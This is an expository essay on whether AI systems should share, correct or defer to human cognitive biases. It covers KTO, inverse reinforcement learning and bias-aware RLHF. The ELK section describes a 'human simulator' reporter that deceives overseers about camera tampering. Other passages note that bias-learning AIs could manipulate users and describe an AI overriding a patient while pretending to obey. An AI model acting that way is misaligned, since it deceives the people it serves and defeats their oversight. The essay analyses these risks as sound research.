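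Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values for factor *i*, such as number of dependents, and $h_i$ is the curve for that factor. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley-Terry model with each patient's score split into parts.

Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any dependents and nothing extra for having more than one. A patient with one dependent and a patient with four then score the same on this factor. A model with a fixed weight per dependent would score the patient with four higher, however carefully a developer fitted it.

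Cousins and colleagues derive the formula from a few axioms, or basic rules that choices should obey:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- A person's preferences between A and B and between B and C determine their preference between A and C.
- The effect of changing two facts about a patient follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

They add a technical condition that every strength of preference occurs somewhere among the possible patients. In one version, they relax the third axiom so that one fact can alter how much another matters.

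The researchers tested the model on 15 people in one study and 40 in another, fitting it to each person separately. It correctly predicted an average of 90% of choices in both studies. Logistic regression, a standard method with fixed weights, scored 90% and 89%. The model outperformed logistic regression on simulated people programmed to use heuristics, with 89% against 85%.

Predictive accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to think the real participants used the rules the model found. The better evidence comes from the simulations, where the researchers knew the true rule. One simulated person gave patients one point for having any dependents and one point for waiting more than six years, and the learned curves showed both thresholds. For one real participant, the curves suggested that a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and that extra years of life counted only for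 patients without dependents. Cousins and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether users understand and trust these descriptions.

The axioms also exclude some human errors. A model that obeys them cannot favour whichever patient comes first or rank patients in a cycle, as real people sometimes do. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly an idealised version of the person. The same is true of the alignment to axioms that Rodemann and colleagues recommend. The model can still copy other shortcuts. Someone who ignores the number of dependents may have concluded that having any dependents should count the same, however many there are, or may just be saving effort, and the model copies the rule in both cases.

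### Human biases built into training

Some researchers have put human biases into the training procedure on purpose. They started from prospect theory, in which Tversky and Kahneman described the value of an outcome *z*, relative to a reference point $z_0$, with this function:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

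The numbers are medians from experiments with money. A gain of \$100 has a value of about 58, and a loss of \$100 has a value of about −129. Weighing losses more heavily than equal gains is called loss aversion. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this idea to language models in a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The method needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, which is easier to collect than a comparison of two answers. In place of dollars, it measures how much more probable an answer is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference copy. Training is meant to push good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it.

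The researchers replaced Tversky and Kahneman's curve with an S-shaped one that flattens at both ends, so answers far from the reference point have little effect on training. This can be useful when a rater has mislabelled an answer, since the label may be so implausible under the model that training largely ignores it. For the same reason, training can also ignore correct but difficult examples.

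Ethayarajh and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, using the same starting model and data for both. Their method scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 40.0% for direct preference optimisation. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 52.6% against 44.1%. The two methods differed by less than a point on tests of general knowledge and programming.

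Only some parts of the human curve helped. With a straight line in place of the S-shape, the score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed to 6.1%. But the standard version of the method has no loss aversion, because it gives good and bad answers equal weight. Giving bad answers twice the weight, which is close to the human figure of 2.25, lowered the mathematics score to 47.0% and the BIG-Bench Hard score to 30.5%, though programming improved slightly. Doubling the weight of good answers instead also lowered the mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard scores. The method remained in use after the small models of 2024, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

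A successor, *Humanline* (2025), uses the other half of prospect theory, which concerns probability. People tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight. In a gamble with a 60% chance of \$50 and a 20% chance of \$100, a person might treat the chances as 50% and 30%. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, who wrote the paper, use this distortion to explain why online training, in which a model keeps writing new answers and learning from their scores, usually works better than offline training on a fixed set of answers. They argue that a model's fresh answers are closer to what people imagine it producing. They also prove that clipping, which developers introduced to keep training stable, is a special case of a procedure that imitates the human distortion.

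The humanline method makes two changes that developers can apply to cheaper offline training. It regularly updates the reference copy, so that the model is compared with a recent version of itself. It also clips more thoroughly. In the main experiments, a word stopped influencing training once its probability fell below 0.22 times or rose above 4.48 times its probability in the reference copy.

In tests of following instructions, models trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as many comparisons against a stronger model as models trained offline. Humanline closed that gap using the offline data, and with one algorithm it ran more than six times faster than online training. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, a small model scored 59.3% with either humanline or online training, although humanline collected new answers 64 times less often. Ethayarajh said the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used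 a combination of online training and humanline, according to *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Ethayarajh works.

These gains are real, but the psychological explanation for them is less certain. Most of humanline's improvement came from updating the reference copy, and the clipping that represents distorted probability added less. Liu and colleagues also assume that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's answers in the same way they misjudge those of monetary gambles, but nobody has measured whether they do.

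In both methods, the borrowed bias affects how much the model learns from each example, but that doesn't necessarily make the finished model choose as people do. A model trained with a loss-averse curve could still give a patient the same advice whether the odds are described as 90% survival or 10% mortality. The experiments measured performance on tasks, so they are evidence that a human bias can be a useful engineering tool, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI should share human reasoning.

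### Biases as adaptations

A more direct defence of human biases is that many of them are not defects. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026), Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi question an assumption behind efforts to remove biases from language models, namely that biases do not help people think. They argue, much as Gigerenzer does, that a physician's choice of wording can give the patient useful information.

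Dentella and colleagues question the second assumption, that a model without biases would be neutral. They imagine a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction stays on course. Removing the bias means deciding that the car should turn, which is also a moral choice. Developers could try to remove every bias or keep the ones that work well in practice, but keeping some requires someone to decide what "well" means, and the answer may vary with culture, age or illness.

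This is a good argument against treating "unbiased" as a synonym for "correct". It is a weaker argument for leaving biases alone, because keeping a bias also needs a reason. Dentella and colleagues themselves note that language models respond only partly to context. If a bias is useful because people apply it in the right situations, a model that has learned the bias but not when to apply it may get the drawbacks without the benefit.

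Two main accounts explain why a shortcut might be useful, and they have different consequences for machines. In Gigerenzer's account, a shortcut's usefulness depends on the environment. When evidence is scarce and the future may differ from the past, a complicated method can fit chance patterns in the data that won't last. A doctor with 20 past cases may predict better by counting three warning signs than by calculating a precise weight for each of 30 signs.

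The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths look instead to the limits of the mind. In what they call resource-rational analysis, the best way of thinking, $h^*$, is the one with the greatest benefit after subtracting the cost of the thinking itself:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left(\mathbb{E}[\text{benefit of } h] - \text{cost of } h\right)$$

Anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little, can be the best use of limited thinking time. Suppose a person's estimate starts 40 units from the truth, and each second of thought halves the remaining error. The person loses one point for each unit of error in the final estimate and three points for each second of thought. The first three seconds remove 20, 10 and 5 units of error, so each saves more points than it uses. A fourth would remove only 2.5 units, so the person should stop with an error of 5. That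 error is always on the side of the starting number, which makes it a bias, but thinking for more or less time would lose more points overall.

A machine that loses 0.01 points for each step on the same problem should continue for 11 steps and stop with an error of about 0.02. Training it to match the person's estimate would make its error 250 times as large for no benefit. Machines also have limits, since computing costs money and users dislike waiting, but there is no reason to expect the shortcuts that suit a brain short of time and memory to be the best ones for a machine.

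This reply has less force against Gigerenzer's account. Faster hardware does not create more evidence, so a machine with the same 20 cases might also do better by counting three warning signs, though a machine with millions of patient records usually would not. Whether an AI should use a human heuristic therefore depends on why the heuristic helps people. If it helps because evidence is scarce, an AI that lacks the same evidence has grounds to use it. If it helps because thinking is slow or effortful for people, the AI may only need to know about it to understand the people who use it.

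### Translating between two models

An AI could also keep its own way of understanding the world and translate the parts that people need. One such proposal treats alignment as a problem between two parties who have observed the same thing differently and want different things from it. They need a shared description that each can accept as an extension of their own, but it only has to cover the matter at hand, what each party wants, and what they can do.

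For example, an AI may have learned from thousands of scans how a tumour is likely to grow, while the patient knows how exhausting the trips to hospital are. They exchange information, update their views of the situation, and look for a plan that both expect to be good. If they find none, they exchange more. AI systems will probably come to know more than people about most subjects, so under this proposal people would do most of the learning.

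Even with translation, some case for convergence remains. The same proposal recommends giving AI systems more of the human habits of generalising from evidence, such as looking for a few simple causes, because similar minds are easier to translate between. This is a much weaker requirement than sharing people's conclusions.

Making sure that the AI really translates is difficult. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People use the forecast to approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan could also look good because it leads to someone tampering with the camera.

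If the predictor correctly forecasts the picture from a tampered camera, something in its internal state must represent the tampering. So the developers train another part, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They want the reporter to be a direct translator. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, a direct translator would find the diamond among those points and express its location in human terms.

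Training could instead produce what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator. This kind of reporter takes the forecast video, works out what a person would believe after watching it, and gives that as its answer. The failure happens in stages:

1. The developers collect videos of simple situations, in which people can tell whether the diamond is there, and use people's answers as the correct ones.
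2. On these videos, what a person would believe is also what is true. The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers, so the training data cannot distinguish them.
3. Suppose the people labelling 1,000 videos are fooled by 10 of them. The direct translator, which reports the truth, disagrees with 10 labels. The human simulator reproduces all 1,000, mistakes included, so training now favours it.
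4. Later, the AI considers a more sophisticated plan. A thief will take the diamond, and the camera will go on showing it in place. The predictor's internal state represents the theft.
5. The developers ask whether the diamond is still in the vault. A direct translator would answer no. The human simulator answers yes, because a person watching the video would think so, and the developers approve the plan.

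In this case, the AI models the world correctly but gives a wrong answer, because training rewarded agreement with human belief. This is the clearest way model convergence could transfer human mistakes to a system that would otherwise avoid them. The human simulator would get a perfect score if a developer measured how closely its conclusions matched those of a thoughtful person watching the same video.

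An AI that gives familiar reasons for an answer it reached another way would fail Keswani and colleagues' other requirement, that an AI accurately report the reasoning it used. They say that many current alignment methods offer no way to verify this, and that the written reasoning of language models often differs from the computation that produced the answer. Familiar reasoning is therefore dangerous when people cannot check that it is genuine, because its familiarity makes them less likely to look further.

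More careful labelling would remove the mistakes in stage 3, but the two reporters would still agree on every example. Christiano and colleagues also consider having a person plan the tampering and then label the video, since that person knows what happened even if others are fooled. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but one that imitates the most perceptive possible viewer would still pass and would miss tampering that depends on physics no person understands.

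Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would find the human simulator or the direct translator, but they look for methods that work even in the worst case. Later attempts to favour the direct translator ran into similar trouble. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers. Whenever the video left a person unsure, the simulator would pick at random from the possibilities the person considered plausible, so its answers would vary without revealing anything the predictor knew.

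## The case for learning what people value and setting their mistakes aside

The human simulator fails because it is trained on what people believe as if it were true. A developer can make a similar mistake about values by assuming that people's choices match what they want. Some researchers therefore want an AI to explain people's choices by both their values and their mistakes, then use its own reasoning to pursue the values. If a patient cancels an operation after reading that 10% of patients die, the AI would try to work out how much of the decision came from the patient's priorities and how much from the wording.

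### Inferring goals from behaviour

The main technical method for learning what people value is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed it in 2000 to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a goal. An engineer who cannot write a formula for good driving can record skilled drivers, infer how they trade speed against safety, and give the inferred reward function to a self-driving car. A car that has learned the drivers' goal as well as their movements can apply it on roads they never saw, and may drive better than they did.

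To get from choices to values, the system needs an assumption about how people choose. Most methods assume that people choose optimally apart from "decision-noise", as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) puts it. If $U(a)$ is the value of option *a* to a person, the usual formula for the probability that they choose it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha U(b)}}$$

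where the sum covers all the available options. The number $\alpha$ is the rationality parameter. At zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows they pick the best option more and more reliably. With two options and $\alpha = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a one-point advantage means that the person picks the better option 73% of the time. The same advantage gives 52% if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 95% if it is 3.

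The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that a person never chooses a worse option more often than a better one. The system must therefore infer that whatever someone chooses most often is what they value most. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If this person gives in to nine cravings out of ten, the formula values smoking above abstaining by $\ln 9 / \alpha$, or 2.2 points when $\alpha$ is 1. Observing the same behavior for another year would only make the system more certain that the person prefers smoking.

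Delay can mislead the system in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. They ran two models on her choices. The first assumed that she chooses well apart from random errors. Such a person would write a paper she cared about on the first day, since waiting gains nothing, so each day of delay counted as evidence that she didn't care. After six days, the model assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than avoiding the work. When she wrote it, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed all nine days to random errors. The second model also allowed for a bias towards the present, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

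False beliefs cause similar errors. If someone walks to a cafe without knowing that it has closed, a system that assumes full knowledge infers that they like walking. It would likewise infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it. Checking the system's predictions may not reveal the problem. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

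*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications and that this can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. It also cites evidence that these errors shrink as the model of behaviour improves, which suggests that describing people's mistakes more accurately would help.

### Alice and the doughnut shop

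To infer what people value, Evans and colleagues modelled two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and time inconsistency, which means making plans and later abandoning them. They modelled time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where *k* sets how impatient the person is. The value falls steeply at first and then flattens, so someone may take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, yet prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days. When day 30 arrives, they change their mind and take the \$100.

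In their main example, Alice can eat at a vegetarian cafe or at either of two branches of a doughnut shop. She sets off towards the cafe by the shortest route, which passes the more distant doughnut branch, but stops there for a doughnut. To see how discounting explains this, suppose a meal at the cafe is worth 10 to her, a doughnut is worth 4, and *k* is 1. The nearer branch is 3 steps from her starting point, the other branch is 4, and the cafe is 6.

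| | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut, nearer branch | 4/4 = 1.00 | |
| Doughnut, second branch | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/1 = 4.00 |
| Cafe | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

At the start, the cafe looks best to Alice. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut is immediate and the cafe is still two steps away, so she chooses the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee this. Beth, their second character, has similar values but knows that she would give in, so she takes a detour of 7 steps that avoids the shop. The cafe is then worth 10/8, or 1.25, still more than the nearer doughnut.

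The system has to work backward from Alice's route to her values. If she had wanted a doughnut most, she would have gone to the nearer branch. Her route makes sense only if her choices are very noisy or if she is naive and set out for the cafe. In the second case, she must value the cafe more than a doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut when she passed it.

Allowing for people's mistakes can reverse the conclusion suggested by a simple count of their choices. In another test, one person chose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. A model that assumed no time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model, which allowed for it, gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, because she took a detour on her one visit there, which looks like an effort to avoid temptation.

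The researchers then asked people to interpret the same routes. When 120 participants knew that the character had chosen the cafe before and had accurate beliefs, they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Without that background, participants more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as that Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. In the test with three meals, 54% of 50 participants (margin of error 7 points) thought the person preferred the cafe.

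That last result is nearly an even split, and the model's estimate was not much further from even. The experiments show that the system can draw inferences like an ordinary observer's, but they cannot show whether those inferences are right, because the characters were invented and the researchers used human judgement as the standard. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such systems.

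### Why the mistakes are the hard part

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argues that this approach depends on a piece nobody knows how to supply. To set practical obstacles aside, he imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The AI must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open.

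An AI with the table could imitate the person perfectly, but it would also repeat the person's mistakes. To do better, it has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to correct. A model of the person's mistakes supplies that information, so Christiano calls it "the main affair" rather than a refinement to add later. Standard machine learning cannot find such a model by improving its predictions, because the table already predicts every decision.

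Simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. Christiano doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions come from many interacting mental processes. He does not expect to find the answer in biology either. Reproductive success may be the best single account of what the human brain optimises, but it is not what most people want an AI to pursue for them.

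### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned a version of this worry into mathematics. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* contains what the person values. The planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation:

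$$p(R) = \pi$$

The AI knows the policy $\pi$ completely and must infer the reward function *R*. But many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy, much as many pairs of numbers have the same sum. For example, under Alice's policy, she goes into the doughnut shop when she reaches its door. At least three very different accounts predict this.

| | Values | Way of choosing | Prediction |
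|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | Going in scores 1, walking on scores 0 | Takes the highest score | Goes in |
| Anti-rational agent | Going in scores −1, walking on scores 0 | Takes the lowest score | Goes in |
| Agent with a fixed habit | Everything scores 0 | Follows a list of actions that ignores scores | Goes in |

Armstrong and Mindermann's construction does the same for every other line of the policy. In each situation, the first account gives a score of 1 to whatever Alice would do, the second gives it −1, and the third gives no score at all. The three accounts therefore predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation or experiment on her behaviour could show which is right. But they have very different implications for how to help her. The first implies that an AI should make doughnuts easier to get, the second that it should keep her away from them, and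 the third that nothing matters to her.

Most people would reject the last two accounts as contrived. Scientists often exclude contrived theories by preferring the simplest one that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, and show that the principle fails here:

1. A program that contains any planner and reward function can produce the policy by applying one to the other. This takes very little extra code, so no account that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
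2. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce each of the three accounts in the table. They are therefore about as simple as any account can be.
3. Now take the correct account, whatever it is. Reverse the sign of all the values, and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few symbols.

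The third step of the proof shows that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's true values from their exact opposite. The proof assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct account is much more complicated than the three in the table, because it has to include the size of every bias. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, Occam's razor favours the wrong accounts. Even if they are wrong, the third step still leaves the AI unable to choose between Alice's values and their reverse.

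Inference can still work despite the theorem. Evans and colleagues reached sensible conclusions about Alice because they considered only people who do not discount, naive discounters and sophisticated discounters, which excluded anti-rational people before they looked at any data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some such exclusion is unavoidable and that evidence from behaviour cannot justify it. They compare this with David Hume's argument that facts about how things are never establish how they ought to be.

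### When the form of the bias is known

A developer who correctly assumes that people discount hyperbolically, and who has unlimited data on their behavior, may still be unable to infer enough about what they value. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

Their example is a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1 point, exercising −16, and the later benefit 30. With *k* equal to 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance. Once the person has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive discounter therefore buys the membership but doesn't exercise.

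Suppose a second person enjoys buying the membership (1 point), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). As with the first person, buying is worth 1 in advance and exercising is worth −1 at the gym. The two people behave identically, even in how often they make random errors, but they need different help. Without discounting, the first gains 13 points by exercising and should be encouraged to do it, while the second is better off going home. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity arises in nearly all environments when an AI tries to work out what a hyperbolic discounter would do if their preferences were more consistent.

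Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found a similar limit for people who misperceive results. Suppose a treatment works half the times a patient uses it. The patient notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, so the treatment seems to work 70% of the time. On average, this patient will make the same choices as an unbiased patient whose treatment actually works 70% of the time. An AI that sees only their choices cannot tell the two patients apart.

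An AI may be able to learn more by intervening. Biechy and colleagues prove that an AI can detect one form of confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more strongly the more confident they are. The AI makes a person's favoured option fail several times in a row, and a strongly biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have stopped. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on what the person already believes. It would also often be unacceptable, since no hospital should make a treatment fail to study a patient's reasoning. An AI that knew the treatment's real success rate would have a much easier task than the AI in the proof.

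Other results are more encouraging. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the AI knows only that the person's choices become nearly optimal over time, it can learn which option is best but has no guarantee of learning how much better it is. If the person's choices remain noisy in the way the standard formula describes, the AI can also learn how strong their preferences are. For example, if someone picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, the AI can infer a gap of about one point when $\alpha$ is 1, whereas if they always pick thrillers, it can infer only that thrillers come first.

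*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reaches a related conclusion about decisions made with incomplete information. A doctor's decision to operate reveals little about their values when a scan clearly shows a tumour, but their decision on an unclear scan reveals how they weigh a missed tumour against needless surgery. The paper shows that an AI can learn from such decisions even when the person decides imperfectly. People's errors can therefore help an AI learn their values, provided it starts with the right assumptions about those errors.

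### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing pieces normative assumptions, because they specify what counts as reasonable behaviour or as a plausible thing to value. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and anger is unpleasant; moral values matter more than matters of taste; and people would want to be rid of their unconscious prejudices. A machine that had only records of behaviour would not know even the first of these, which seems too obvious to mention. A full list would be impossibly long, so Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to add assumptions gradually and see what the AI does with them.

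People's judgements of one another are a promising source of the assumptions an AI needs. Observers regularly say that someone gave in to temptation or lost their temper, and they often agree with each other, as most participants in the doughnut experiments did. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. An AI that learned these assumptions from what people say about each other would have a reason to reject the anti-rational Alice.

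Relying on shared judgements about what is rational works best in obvious cases. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, quotes Owain Evans on a harder one, in which you promise to clean the house but can't resist a friend's invitation to a party. Evans asks whether this is a bias or "your value of living for the moment". Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An AI that relied on shared judgements would have to decide whose to use when they conflict.

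Another source of evidence about what a person values is how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She might want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. She expects to win if she judges the hand by her cards, but to lose if she judges it by Bob's confidence, so staying in the game could serve either goal. Someone who could see that she stayed in because she had calculated good odds from her cards would know that she wanted the money. Doing this for a real person requires knowing what the processes in their brain represent, which is a hard problem of its own.

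### Keeping some biases

When it is unclear whether a preference reflects a value or an error, Armstrong would rather keep it. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence* he writes that he fears losing a real preference more than treating a bias as one. He also expects the biases to do little damage. If a government capped the price of bread once and did nothing else, bakers would make smaller loaves and more cake, and the losses would be modest. Likewise, a capable AI could satisfy an odd preference while giving up little else. For example, many people fear terrorism far more than its death toll warrants. The AI could reassure them with visible security measures while directing most of its effort to reducing larger causes of death.

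Armstrong calls this a weak analogy, and it has two problems. First, it depends on biases being scattered and inconsistent, so that an AI can work around them. The raters' preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues modelled recurs in the same direction across many requests, and optimisation amplifies it. Second, an AI that is good at satisfying the letter of a bias while giving up as little else as possible could do the same to a real preference that it had mistaken for a quirk. Still, the approach has a clear advantage for the heart patient who refuses surgery because of next month's pain. If that preference turned out to be real, an AI that had given it some weight would do less harm than one that had deleted it.

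To separate people's values from their mistakes, an AI must learn what the mistakes are, and Gorman and Armstrong warn that it would then also know how to manipulate people. They argue that developers should teach an AI preferences directly, labelled as preferences, rather than have it learn biases first and deduce preferences from them.

They illustrate this with a simulated video service that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of a video relate to what the user enjoys, and five to tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

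$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user benefits only from a match with their tastes, and loses out if a mediocre video replaces something better to do.

A system that knew everything about the user and tried to get videos watched to the end succeeded 77% of the time, but left the user worse off by about 2.4 points per video. A system with the same knowledge that picked whatever the user would most enjoy got only 46% of videos watched to the end, but left the user better off by about 3 points per video. Among systems that aimed for completed views and started with partial knowledge, the one that knew the user's tastes did the least harm at first, and the one that knew their weaknesses did the most.

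These early differences support Gorman and Armstrong's argument, but they did not last. All the systems that aimed at completed views learned the rest from the user's behaviour, and their losses converged towards 2.4 points. The best and worst final results came from systems that had the same knowledge but different goals. Labelled preferences therefore protect people only if the AI also pursues them, and someone still has to label them.

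### Discounting suspect comparisons

The most direct recent attempt to apply these ideas to language models is *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and colleagues. Developers usually fix the rationality parameter at one value for all of the raters' comparisons. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own value. A language model acts as a judge, reads the request, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The parameter for that comparison is then

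$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and *k* sets how sharply the parameter falls around it. In the larger experiment $\theta$ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so the formula worked almost like a switch. A comparison with *D* = 0.2 had a parameter of 0.998, and one with *D* = 0.6 had a parameter of 0.002. When the parameter is close to zero, the reward model treats the rater's choice as nearly random and learns almost nothing from it.

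One of their examples is the Linda problem. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If three raters choose the impossible answer and one chooses correctly, ordinary training favours the impossible answer. With the new method, a judge that detects the fallacy reduces the weight of those three choices until the correct one outweighs them.

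The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 questions on 30 biases, 29 of which they used. They simulated the raters, who preferred the biased answer in three out of four comparisons. They then trained a reward model on these choices and optimised a small language model, Mistral-7B, against it.

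| Share of correct answers | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the biased choices | 1.8% | about 10% |
| Training with an adjusted parameter | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the model answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly. The adjusted method therefore improved the model even though most of the training examples were wrong, while ordinary training nearly eliminated correct answers. The adjusted method also scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model on BRU, but that test had only 21 questions and the difference was not statistically significant. When simulated raters preferred the biased answer in five out of six comparisons, the CogBias score was still 53.5%. Another model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%, and the training did not significantly change Mistral's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

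These effects are large, but the simulation was favourable to the method because every question in the main experiments had at least one correct comparison. Reducing the parameter discards a biased choice without correcting it. If all the raters made the same mistake about a question, the reward model would have almost no information about that question.

The method's success also depends on how well the judge recognises bias. On the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. On the four kinds that the judge recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point.

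It would be less controversial to discount choices because of raters' working conditions, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose examining, than to judge whether each choice was right. But when Horter and colleagues set the parameter by how likely a question was to provoke bias, ignoring which answer the rater had chosen, the model got 9.4% of BRU questions right, no better than after ordinary training. Such a rule reduces the weight of correct and incorrect choices equally, so the majority still wins. The method itself succeeds because the judge assesses which answer is better.

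What counts as a bias therefore depends on both the researchers and the judge. Researchers chose the biases and the correct answers for the two datasets. For CogBias, they also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its verdicts. The judge, which itself learned from human text, classifies each case. Horter and colleagues assume that raters have true preferences hidden by biases, but some philosophers doubt that such preferences exist. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

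That reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where the standard is a law of probability. It is less convincing for framing, since Gigerenzer disputes what the experiments show. If a rater prefers an answer with the wording "90% survival" because that wording seems to recommend surgery, a judge trained to label this a framing effect will discard a sensible choice. No law of probability determines whether the patient who gives up years of life to avoid pain next month is making a mistake. A judge that labelled the refusal as bias would remove that patient's values from the training data along with other people's mistakes.

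## The case for doing what people ask

Suppose an AI system has allowed for the heart patient's possible mistakes and still estimates that surgery would be better than the cancellation they asked for. People who favour deference give three separate arguments for cancelling anyway. The first is that the decision belongs to the patient. The second is that the system's estimate may be wrong in ways nobody can check. The third is that people can correct an AI that obeys them, while one that overrules them for their own good may resist correction.

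### Refusing, warning and overriding

An AI that disagrees with a request has three options besides obeying silently. It can warn the patient by giving both the survival and the death figures, ask whether they still want to cancel, and cancel if they do. It can refuse to send the cancellation, which leaves the patient free to phone the hospital. Or it can override the patient, for instance by keeping the appointment and pretending to have cancelled it. Of these, only the warning is compatible with deference, because the patient still makes the decision.

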